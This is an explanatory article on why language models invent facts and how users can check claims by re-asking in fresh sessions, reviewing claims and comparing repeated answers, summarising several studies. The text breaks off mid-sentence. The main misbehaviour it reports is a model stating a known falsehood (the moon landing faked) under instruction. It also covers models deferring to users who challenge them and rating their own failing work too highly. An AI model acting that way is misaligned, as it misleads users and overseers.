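# Checking a language model's factual claims by asking it again, and by asking whether it made them up

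## How a model comes to state an invented fact, and three ways of asking about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers contain factual errors, some of which look just like true statements, such as a reference to an invented court case with a docket number or an invented journal article with an author and a year. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Someone who doubts an answer can easily ask the same chatbot again, in the same conversation or a new one, or ask whether it made the answer up. How useful these checks are depends on how the model produced the answer.

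Suppose a user asks a chatbot which study first showed that road noise affects where terns nest. The chatbot replies with an article that does not exist: Halvorsen (2011), "Traffic Noise and Nest Choice in Coastal Terns", *Journal of Shoreline Ecology*.

### How the model writes

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. They also depend on the context, which is all the text the model reads to produce the next token, including the user's messages, any documents or search results, and its own answers so far.

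Training on a passage of text adjusts the model's weights to make similar text more probable. The weights don't label facts with their sources, so the model has no record of sources to check when it generates the name "Halvorsen". Its internal activity may still carry some signal that a name is unfamiliar.

References are easy for a model to imitate under these conditions because their form hardly varies and appears very often in the training data. Each has a surname, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field and a journal with a likely name. The link between a particular author, title and year may appear only once, or never. The model gets the form right either way, so a fluent reference is no evidence that the link is real.

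Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two small demonstrations in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year (2002, 2005 and 2007) and university. The titles all sound like computer science dissertations, but none is correct, and the years are also wrong.

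### Why training and testing reward guesses

Kalai and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to match a large body of text. Their argument compares writing with judging. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and let err be the probability that the pretrained model produces something in E. The same model can serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Now try this judge on a pile that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and write err_iiv ("is it valid") for the share it misclassifies. Then

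err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that one threshold. It should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. So a model whose probabilities do not separate true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones at a substantial rate.

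For facts with no pattern behind them, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data, as a birthday might if it were mentioned only in an obituary. Alan Turing argued that this share estimates how much of the subject is missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, which for a hundred million training examples come to about two percentage points, plus δ. An obscure article on terns is more like a birthday mentioned once in an obituary than like Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong.

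The theorem assumes error-free training data and independent answers, and it applies only to pretrained models. It does not imply that invention is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a fixed database, and outputs "I don't know" when the database has no answer, would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor model of language.

Developers could in principle use later training to stop a model from guessing, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Suppose the model's best guess at the tern study has a 10% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who optimises for the test ends up with a model that guesses. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and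 one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and the 10% guess loses eight points on average.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment, but a result in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) fits it. The researchers used the same question templates to ask models about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about fictitious ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to give a guess some chance of success, while a fictitious one leaves none. If they are right, the riskiest questions are narrow ones about things that exist, such as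 the tern question.

### Invention and other kinds of error

An invented claim is a specific factual statement that a model produced without support in its training data, its context or any source it consulted. Because the definition depends on where the claim came from, an invented claim can be true by luck, as a guessed birthday is about once in 365 tries. Some theories define hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

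Other errors can look the same to a user. Suppose Halvorsen's article did exist, appeared in 2009, and was in the training data. The answer "2011" would then be a misremembered claim, based on a real article but with one detail wrong. If the user had uploaded the article and the chatbot misreported its findings, that would be a misread source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar category, "input hallucination", for misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier user messages.

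A deliberate falsehood is different again, because the model's output contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief. Anthropic measures this with a test called MASK, in which the user's message or the operator's instructions push a model to assert something false. Under such instructions, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, even though its written reasoning described the claim as false.

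Whether asking again can correct an error depends on how the error arose. A model can reread an uploaded article correctly the second time. If an article was in its training data, the model can also produce the right year when sampled again. If the model invented the article, there is no correct version to recover, and the best possible outcome is doubt. Researchers struggle to tell invention from bad recall because they can rarely search a model's training data. Fan and colleagues get around this by requiring citations and counting a claim as a hallucination if nobody can locate the cited source.

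### What a second question has to work with

When the user sends another message, the software gives the model the whole conversation as text, including the model's earlier answer and the new message. Systems often store intermediate computations to save time, but these speed up the reading without adding a record of how the answer arose. The model therefore processes the sentence about Halvorsen much as it would if somebody else had typed it, except that the sentence is marked as part of the chatbot's own turn. This marking matters because models tend to stay consistent with answers marked as their own (consistency pressure).

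A fresh session is a new conversation whose context contains nothing from the earlier one. A new chat window may not be a fresh session if the product carries memories between chats. A fresh session removes the earlier text but doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever gap in the training data led to Halvorsen is still there.

A user can ask about the reference in three ways:

- *Blind re-asking* puts the original question again in a fresh session: "Which study first showed that road noise affects where terns nest?" Halvorsen's name does not appear. The model makes a new draw from the same weights, and the user compares the two answers.
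- *Claim review* shows the model the finished claim: "Did Halvorsen publish an article called 'Traffic Noise and Nest Choice in Coastal Terns' in 2011?" This works in either session. The model now has to judge a statement that is already in front of it.
- *"Did you make this up?"* asks for a self-report, meaning a statement by the model about its own act. In the original conversation the model has its earlier answer to read, but no account of how the answer came about. In a fresh session it does not have even the answer, unless the user pastes it in.

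The inequality above gives some reason to hope that claim review can work. Because it sets only a lower bound on errors in writing, a model could judge claims well and still write false ones, which a review could then catch. But the judge in the theorem is a threshold on the model's probabilities, and the model's answers in words may not match it. The model also judges poorly when the fact is entirely missing from its training data.

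Claim review and the self-report question can also have different correct answers. If the model guessed a year correctly, the claim is true and the honest self-report is "yes, I guessed". If the model repeated an error that many websites share, the claim is false, but the model did not invent it.

### Measuring a check

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and some check flags 25 as suspect. The numbers are again only illustrative.

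| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound claims | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 15 of 25, or 60%. A user who keeps only the claims that passed still has 5 wrong claims among 75, so the chance that a claim is wrong falls from one in five to one in fifteen.

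Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for them. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the check in the table, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The check ranks 1,050 of them correctly and ties on 500, so its AUROC is (1,050 + 250)/1,600, or about 0.81.

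AUROC does not change with the share of claims that are wrong, but precision does. If the same check is applied to 100 claims of which only 4 are wrong, it flags 3 of those and 12 correct ones. The AUROC is still 0.81, but precision drops to 20%, so four out of five flags are false. A reader therefore needs some idea of how often models are wrong to interpret a flag.

### How often current models get facts wrong

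Published error rates depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers everyday use with web search. For GPT-5, now an old model, it gives 4.5% incorrect claims in reasoning mode, with a major error in 4.8% of responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's current flagship, covers conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these should be far above those in ordinary use. The model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but this appears to concern the model's claims about its own capabilities.

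The most current figures for models answering without search come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of hard factual questions across fields such as law, health and software. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for refusals, which amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22 questions in 100 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply about 59 right answers and only 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, because it declines far more often. Roughly one in four of the answers Fable gives is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon.

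The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. On the figures above, Fable's rate would be near 69%, though it gets 22% of all questions wrong. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by refusing nearly every question it can't answer. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

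The *HalluHard* benchmark is more useful for judging the effect of search, although newer models have replaced the ones it covers. Fan and colleagues ran three-turn conversations on legal, research, medical and coding questions. Except in coding, they checked the claims against the sources the model cited. The reference and content columns below cover only the research questions.

| Model | Average error rate | Reference fails | Content unsupported |
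|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removes most references that fail to check out, which are the Halvorsen problem in its pure form. It does much less to stop chatbots from attributing claims to real articles that do not contain them, partly because many of the papers were PDFs that the models could not open. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The content figures are less certain than the reference figures. Another language model judged both, and on a sample of about 120 claims it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% about content.

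## What a fresh session changes

If the user doubts the tern reference and asks "Which study was that?" in the same conversation, Halvorsen's name is already in the context. This makes the model more likely to give the same answer, an effect called consistency pressure. A fresh session removes that pressure, but the model still lacks any facts missing from its training data. The value of a fresh session therefore depends on how many errors persist only because of the pressure, and how many the model would repeat or fail to catch without it.

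In experiments on this question, researchers open a new session, blank out the first answer but keep the rest of the conversation, or move an error from the chatbot's turn into the user's message. The effects are large for errors that the researchers planted and much smaller for factual errors that the models made themselves.

### Errors that lead to further errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave an early demonstration with GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both long since replaced. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and none of the senators or routes existed. A model therefore needed a false claim to support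 a wrong answer, such as a factorisation, which the researchers could extract and test.

GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. It also named John P. Hale as a senator for New Hampshire who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in a new session it correctly gave his college as Bowdoin.

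Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the models answering before they work through the problem. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" in about 96% of cases, and ChatGPT in about 98%. Checking whether a number is prime takes several steps, so a model that starts with the answer has to guess. The guess then stays in the context. After "No, 9677 is not prime", the most likely continuation is a factorisation, even though none exists.

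ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17%. The researchers then started a new session and asked each model about the false claims it had made to support its answers. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

These percentages measure recall. Every claim tested was false, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues also changed two things at once, by starting a new session and asking a narrower question. Asking "Is 13 a factor of 9677?" might have worked in the original conversation too, and answering verification questions separately is itself a way to check claims. Finally, the models could reject most of these claims by testing a division, rereading a list of flights or recalling a real senator's college, but they have nothing comparable to use when the claim is about an invented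 article.

The researchers also tried telling the models to think step by step before answering. This eliminated the errors on senators and cut the error rates to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Current reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, do something similar by default, so they should be less prone to this failure. They can still make mistakes partway through their working. When GPT-4 got a question wrong despite thinking step by step, about 95% of those wrong answers contained a claim it could recognise as false in isolation.

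### Showing and hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the earlier answer more cleanly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then invited the model to give a final answer in a second message.

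In the "shown" condition, the conversation included the model's first answer. In the "hidden" condition, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" and told the model so. The hidden condition is close to a fresh session, except that the conversation still contained the first question and the notice about the missing answer.

The second message also mentioned another, invented language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers either made its advice agree with the first answer, made it contradict that answer, or blanked it out. The table gives the share of questions on which Gemma changed its answer.

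| Advice | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees with first answer | 0% | near 0% |
| Contradicts first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The "about 12%" is not a published figure, but it follows from the average and the other two rows in that column.

The top row is closest to what happens when a user simply asks again. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see that answer and had no new information. It changed about one in eight of its answers when they were hidden, and did so more often when its initial confidence was low. Asking again in the same conversation therefore hides uncertainty that a user would want to see.

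The visible answer also inflated the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. With no advice and the first answer visible, the model's confidence in that answer was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden, the average discrepancy was 0.001.

To test whether Gemma was just copying the text above, the researchers gave it the easy task of choosing which of two numbers was even, and in some runs replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still processing the question. The researchers also tested whether text in the context simply outweighs knowledge in the weights. They invented cities and gave their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the context. Gemma still changed fewer of its answers when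 it could see them (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

The effect did disappear when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, which is not a significant difference. This is the best evidence that consistency pressure depends on the answer being marked as the model's own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also stuck with their answers more often when they could see them.

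If a model draws twice from the same probabilities, its second answer is on average no more accurate than its first, so a changed answer is not necessarily a corrected one. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 two-option questions right, then changes 12 answers when asked again without seeing its first answers. If its accuracy stays at 75%, six of those changes correct a wrong answer and six replace a right answer with a wrong one. Comparing the two sets still helps the user, because half of the 12 first answers that changed were wrong, compared with 19 of the 88 (22%) that stayed the same. But the user can't find those 19 wrong answers this way, because they didn't change, and some errors recur in every session.

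### Too much weight on contradiction

Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite problem when the advice contradicted the model. Suppose the model gives option b an 80% chance of being right, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks a. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in b should fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

so the model should still choose b. In the hidden condition, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule justified. A shift of that size here would take it from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch to a. Advice that agreed with the first answer had roughly the right weight, with a ratio of 1.1.

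An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it followed contrary advice from such an adviser more than half the time, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Seeing its first answer made Gemma less likely to switch, but after allowing for the boost from seeing that answer, the researchers calculated that it still overweighted the contrary advice by a factor of two.

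Challenging a chatbot, as users are often advised to do, can push it toward the user's opinion. "Are you sure? I thought it was 2009" may overcome the pressure to stay consistent with its earlier answer, but the model may then switch to 2009 whether or not that is correct. Models are known to give way to users who doubt them, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings could be responsible, since it may reward deference. A fresh session avoids this problem only if the user leaves the doubt out of the new question.

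### The same error in the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own turn and in the user's message. In one published example, the error is giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. When "The answer is 3" appeared in the model's own turn and the model continued from there, it left the error alone. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model corrected the error in its reply.

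Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school maths problems with a planted mistake in the working, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes from solutions written by language models. The "blind spot" compares how often a model reaches the correct answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

On the school maths problems, models reached the correct answer 18.3% of the time when the error was in their own turn and 88.1% when it was in the user's message. These averages give a blind spot of about 79%. Across all three sets and 14 open-source models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that almost two-thirds of the corrections the models could make disappeared when the error was in their own turn.

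Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and moved them into the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. For factual errors, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76 and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of 130. These rates are far below two-thirds, so a fresh session shouldn't be assumed to fix that share of factual errors.

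The two results differ so much mainly because they concern different errors. Planted errors appear in problems that the model can usually solve, so it is able to correct most of them. A model's own errors often occur because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and moving an error to another part of the conversation does not supply that knowledge.

The two figures also have different denominators. The 64.5% is a share of the corrections the model makes when the error is the user's, and the 4.3–10.8% is a share of all the model's own errors in the test. The blind-spot formula would be useless for those errors, because the model had by definition left all of them uncorrected in its own turn. The formula would give 100% whether the model could correct one of them elsewhere or nearly all of them.

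The lower figures are more relevant to someone checking an obscure reference, although they may understate what a fresh session can do. Tsui counted a case as a success only if the model reached the correct answer, but a reply that merely casts doubt on an invented article would be useful too. The models were also far smaller than those behind the main chatbots. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

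The 64.5% may also exaggerate the effect of staying in the same conversation. When the error was in the model's own turn, nobody asked the model to check it, so the test measured whether it would correct itself unprompted. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error remained in the model's own turn. An explicit request to recheck might have a similar effect, but Tsui did not test one.

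Training seems to be the cause. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the example answers that developers use to train chatbots. In ordinary collections, the typical answer contained none, so the models had few examples of answers that correct themselves halfway through. In two of the collections built from the output of reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

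Tsui also found signs of the effect in the internal activity of two small models. Shifting a model's activity along the average difference between the two versions makes it process an error in its own turn more like one in the user's message. On the school maths problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, about halfway to the 65.2% it achieved when the error was in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect.

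Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This is encouraging for users of current chatbots, but the finding covers mistakes a model can correct by working through the problem again, not facts it never learned.

### Reviewing finished work

A user who already has a complete answer may prefer to have it reviewed. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge their own work in three settings. The models wrote patches for real programming problems, chosen because tests can establish whether a patch is correct. They then rated how likely their patches were to be correct in the same response, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

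The model's ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. This means that out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the ratings ordered about 1 wrongly in a new context, compared with 8 and 11 in the original conversation. Most of the difference came from failing patches, which the model rated higher when it had just written them.

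These figures concern patches by GPT-5, a reasoning model, so reasoning does not remove every form of the problem. The effect depended on which model wrote the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own earlier work. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models somehow recognise what they have written.

Simply telling a model who wrote something had little effect. In a new context, Khullar and colleagues labelled insecure patches as the model's own, as another model's, or not at all, and the average security-risk ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that one sentence about authorship made the whole effect disappear, because that sentence disowned an answer the conversation had presented as the model's own.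 Khullar and colleagues were instead trying to create a sense of ownership where the conversation gave no sign of it.

A new context may help less with factual claims. Khullar and colleagues also tested question answering, where the bias was weaker, less consistent and absent in some models. They attribute this partly to their use of fixed answers that the models had not written themselves. Another reason to expect less benefit is that a model can find a bug by reading the code, but it cannot tell from the text of a reference whether the article exists.

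*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment closer to what an ordinary user would do. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the single review in the same session, which had two. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

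| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | Factual errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 48% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 50% |
| Fresh session, work and original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 41% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 40% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but it did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). If the fresh and single reviews were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. For factual errors, the single same-session review was slightly ahead, 50% to 48%.

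These figures come from the second version of the paper. In the first, Song claimed that a fresh review beat all three alternatives, but based the statistical tests on one run. The fresh review had an F1 of 37.2% in that run, but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review. The model had written its findings into result files through a script, and 92% of the descriptions for that run appeared word for word in the script, so Song could not confirm that they were genuine reviews. The second version's narrower conclusion depends on this exclusion, because with the run included, the fresh review would again be significantly better than every alternative.

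The comparison has other weaknesses. The model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in fresh ones. English may have helped it reason, but it may also have lowered the fresh sessions' scores, because the automatic scoring compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The scoring also counted every finding that did not match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it identified a real flaw, so true precision may be higher than the low figures reported.

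Even so, no form of review caught more than half of the planted factual errors, and some of those were easy for a model to recognise. One script, for example, credited OpenAI with creating the Model Context Protocol, which is Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. An invented study of terns would probably be harder for a model to recognise.

Song's paper provides an example. A fresh session reviewed the first draft and found 15 errors, including two serious mismatches between the abstract and the tables, but it missed the errors in the references. A second fresh session focused on the references and found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries, three of which listed co-authors who did not belong. For the second version, Song checked every citation against its source and still found author lists and publication details to correct. This is only one anecdote, but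 it involves the same kind of error as Halvorsen.

The subject of a claim also affects how well a model can review it. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked models to check claims in news reports that they or other models had written. The models did better on national and international stories than on local ones, and better on facts that stay the same than on facts that change. They were also better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones, which is a weakness here because the user is mainly looking for false claims. Adding search results let the models assess more claims but also led to more wrong verdicts.

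### How to ask again

For blind re-asking, the new question should contain nothing that came from the first answer. Leaving out Halvorsen's name is not enough if the user asks about "the coastal tern study", because "coastal" came from the invented title. The question should also not mention a previous answer or any doubts about it.

The wording of the original question may lead the model to invent an answer. For example, "Which study first showed that road noise affects where terns nest?" assumes that such a study exists. Repeating the question word for word in a fresh session makes the two answers easy to compare. It then makes sense to open another fresh session and ask, "Has any study tested whether road noise affects where terns nest? If you don't know of one, say so." This version doesn't assume that the study exists, and it allows the model to say it doesn't know.

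The user can usually leave out background as well. In Song's experiment, fresh reviews did somewhat worse when the model saw the original instructions with the finished work than when it saw the work alone, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). The model needs enough information to understand the question, but it doesn't need to know what the user hoped to find.

Claim review carries a different risk. The user has to paste in the claim, so the model may treat it as something the user believes and agree with it. Models do correct users when they can work out the answer. In Tsui's experiment, they corrected 91% of trivial errors and 88% of errors in school maths. But a model can't work out whether an obscure article exists, and the pasted text may be the strongest evidence in the context that it does. None of these experiments compared the same obscure claim with and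 without a sign that the user believed it, so the size of this risk is unknown.

The wording should therefore give no hint of the answer the user expects. "I'm citing this in my thesis, it's correct, isn't it?" invites agreement, while "This looks fake" supplies the kind of contradiction that Gemma overweighted. A more neutral request would be:

> Here is a reference from an unknown source. Is it correct, wrong in some detail, or nonexistent, or can you not tell?

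The exact wording of the request probably matters less than whether it expresses an opinion. Khullar and colleagues tried several neutral wordings, including "objectively judge this" and "judge this fairly", and the ratings changed only slightly.

A user can also test whether the model is merely agreeing by opening another fresh session and pasting in an altered citation, with the same title but a different author and year. If the model confirms that too, its confirmation of the Halvorsen citation is very weak evidence that the citation is correct.

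Each of these questions needs its own session. Once the model has answered the blind question, that answer is in the context and marked as the model's own, so a claim review in the same session would again be subject to consistency pressure. If the user plans to ask only one or two of the questions, the blind question should come first, because it gives the user an answer that the original claim has not influenced, to compare with that claim.

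Finally, the new session must actually be fresh. Some chatbot products save notes about a user, or retrieve passages from earlier chats, and insert them into the context of new ones. A saved note that the user is "writing a chapter on Halvorsen's work on terns" would give the model the name before the user had typed anything. Standing instructions and files attached to a shared project can also reveal it. A temporary chat, or one with memory switched off, is safer for a blind question if the product offers it, but the user should check the current help page to see exactly what the setting excludes. Asking the chatbot what it remembers is not a reliable test, because the software may retrieve an old passage only when a new question resembles it.

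## What agreement between repeated answers shows

Blind re-asking gives the user a second answer to compare with the first. Researchers extend this by asking a model the same question several times, in sessions that share no context, and measuring how far the answers agree. This agreement check assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, but that its guesses will vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so three samples were enough to show the variation expected from guessing.

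Disagreement between repeated answers is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every session, and another company's model may give it too.

### Turning repeated answers into a score

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed an agreement check for long answers from chatbots that don't reveal their token probabilities. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write Wikipedia-style articles on 238 subjects, mostly people. They labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand and found major errors in 40%, minor errors in 33% and no errors in 27%.

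For each article, GPT-3 wrote 20 more versions from the same instruction. The researchers tried five ways of comparing the original with these versions. In the best one, they showed a language model one version and one sentence from the original, and asked whether the version supported the sentence. "Yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average over the 20 versions was the sentence's suspicion score. A sentence that 15 versions supported would score 0.25.

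Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the check flags more sentences. Random flagging scores 73%, the share of all sentences that are wrong, and the check scored 93%. A harder test was to find the major errors in articles that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. Random flagging scored 30%, GPT-3's own token probabilities 39% and the check 53%. The check's score rose to 65% when the researchers gave it the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 versions sampled from GPT-3.

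Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With four samples, the scores for whole articles had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings, compared with 0.78 with 20 samples.

One weakness of this design is that "no" can simply mean that a version left the detail out. A true but minor fact may therefore look suspicious because GPT-3 mentioned it only now and then. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by asking a specific question each time. Their method has three steps:

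1. Put the same question to the model several times. They used ten answers in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. GPT-3.5 made these judgements.
3. Compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups.

If p is the share of answers in a group, then

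entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the user asks about the terns in ten fresh sessions. Seven answers name Halvorsen, two name Lindqvist and one names Moreau. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different names would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers name Halvorsen, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. It would also be 0 if Halvorsen's article existed and all ten answers were right, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the answers are true.

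Chatbot users could apply only this version, which just counts answers. The full version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" reports tests on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school maths. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged only 0.69, because it treats two wordings of one answer as a disagreement. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the best one was true averaged 0.70. The researchers also checked 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, by turning each claim into questions and drawing three new answers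 to each question. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers requires some judgement. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty. The answers "Halvorsen (2011)" and "Halvorsen (2012)" agree if the user wants to know who did the study, but not if they need the year.

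### Why agreement need not mean truth

The step from "the answers agree" to "the answer is probably true" needs four premises.

1. The answers are separate draws. In a single conversation, consistency pressure could produce agreement by itself. Truly fresh sessions prevent this.
2. Answers in one group really do mean the same thing. This usually holds for names and dates, if the user decides beforehand how exact the match must be.
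3. A model that has learned a fact produces it on most draws. When this fails, the check raises a false alarm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, give an example in which ChatGPT's main answer to a question about US senators was right and several of its sampled answers were wrong.
4. A model that has not learned a fact gives different wrong answers on different draws, so its errors are independent.

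The fourth premise is the weak one. Suppose that whenever a model gives a wrong answer, each new session has a 0.3 chance of repeating it. The chance that five new sessions all repeat it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. On this assumption, five matching answers would almost rule out an error.

Now suppose that one error in ten is a fixed misconception, which the model repeats every time, and the other nine behave as before. The chance that a wrong answer survives five repeats becomes

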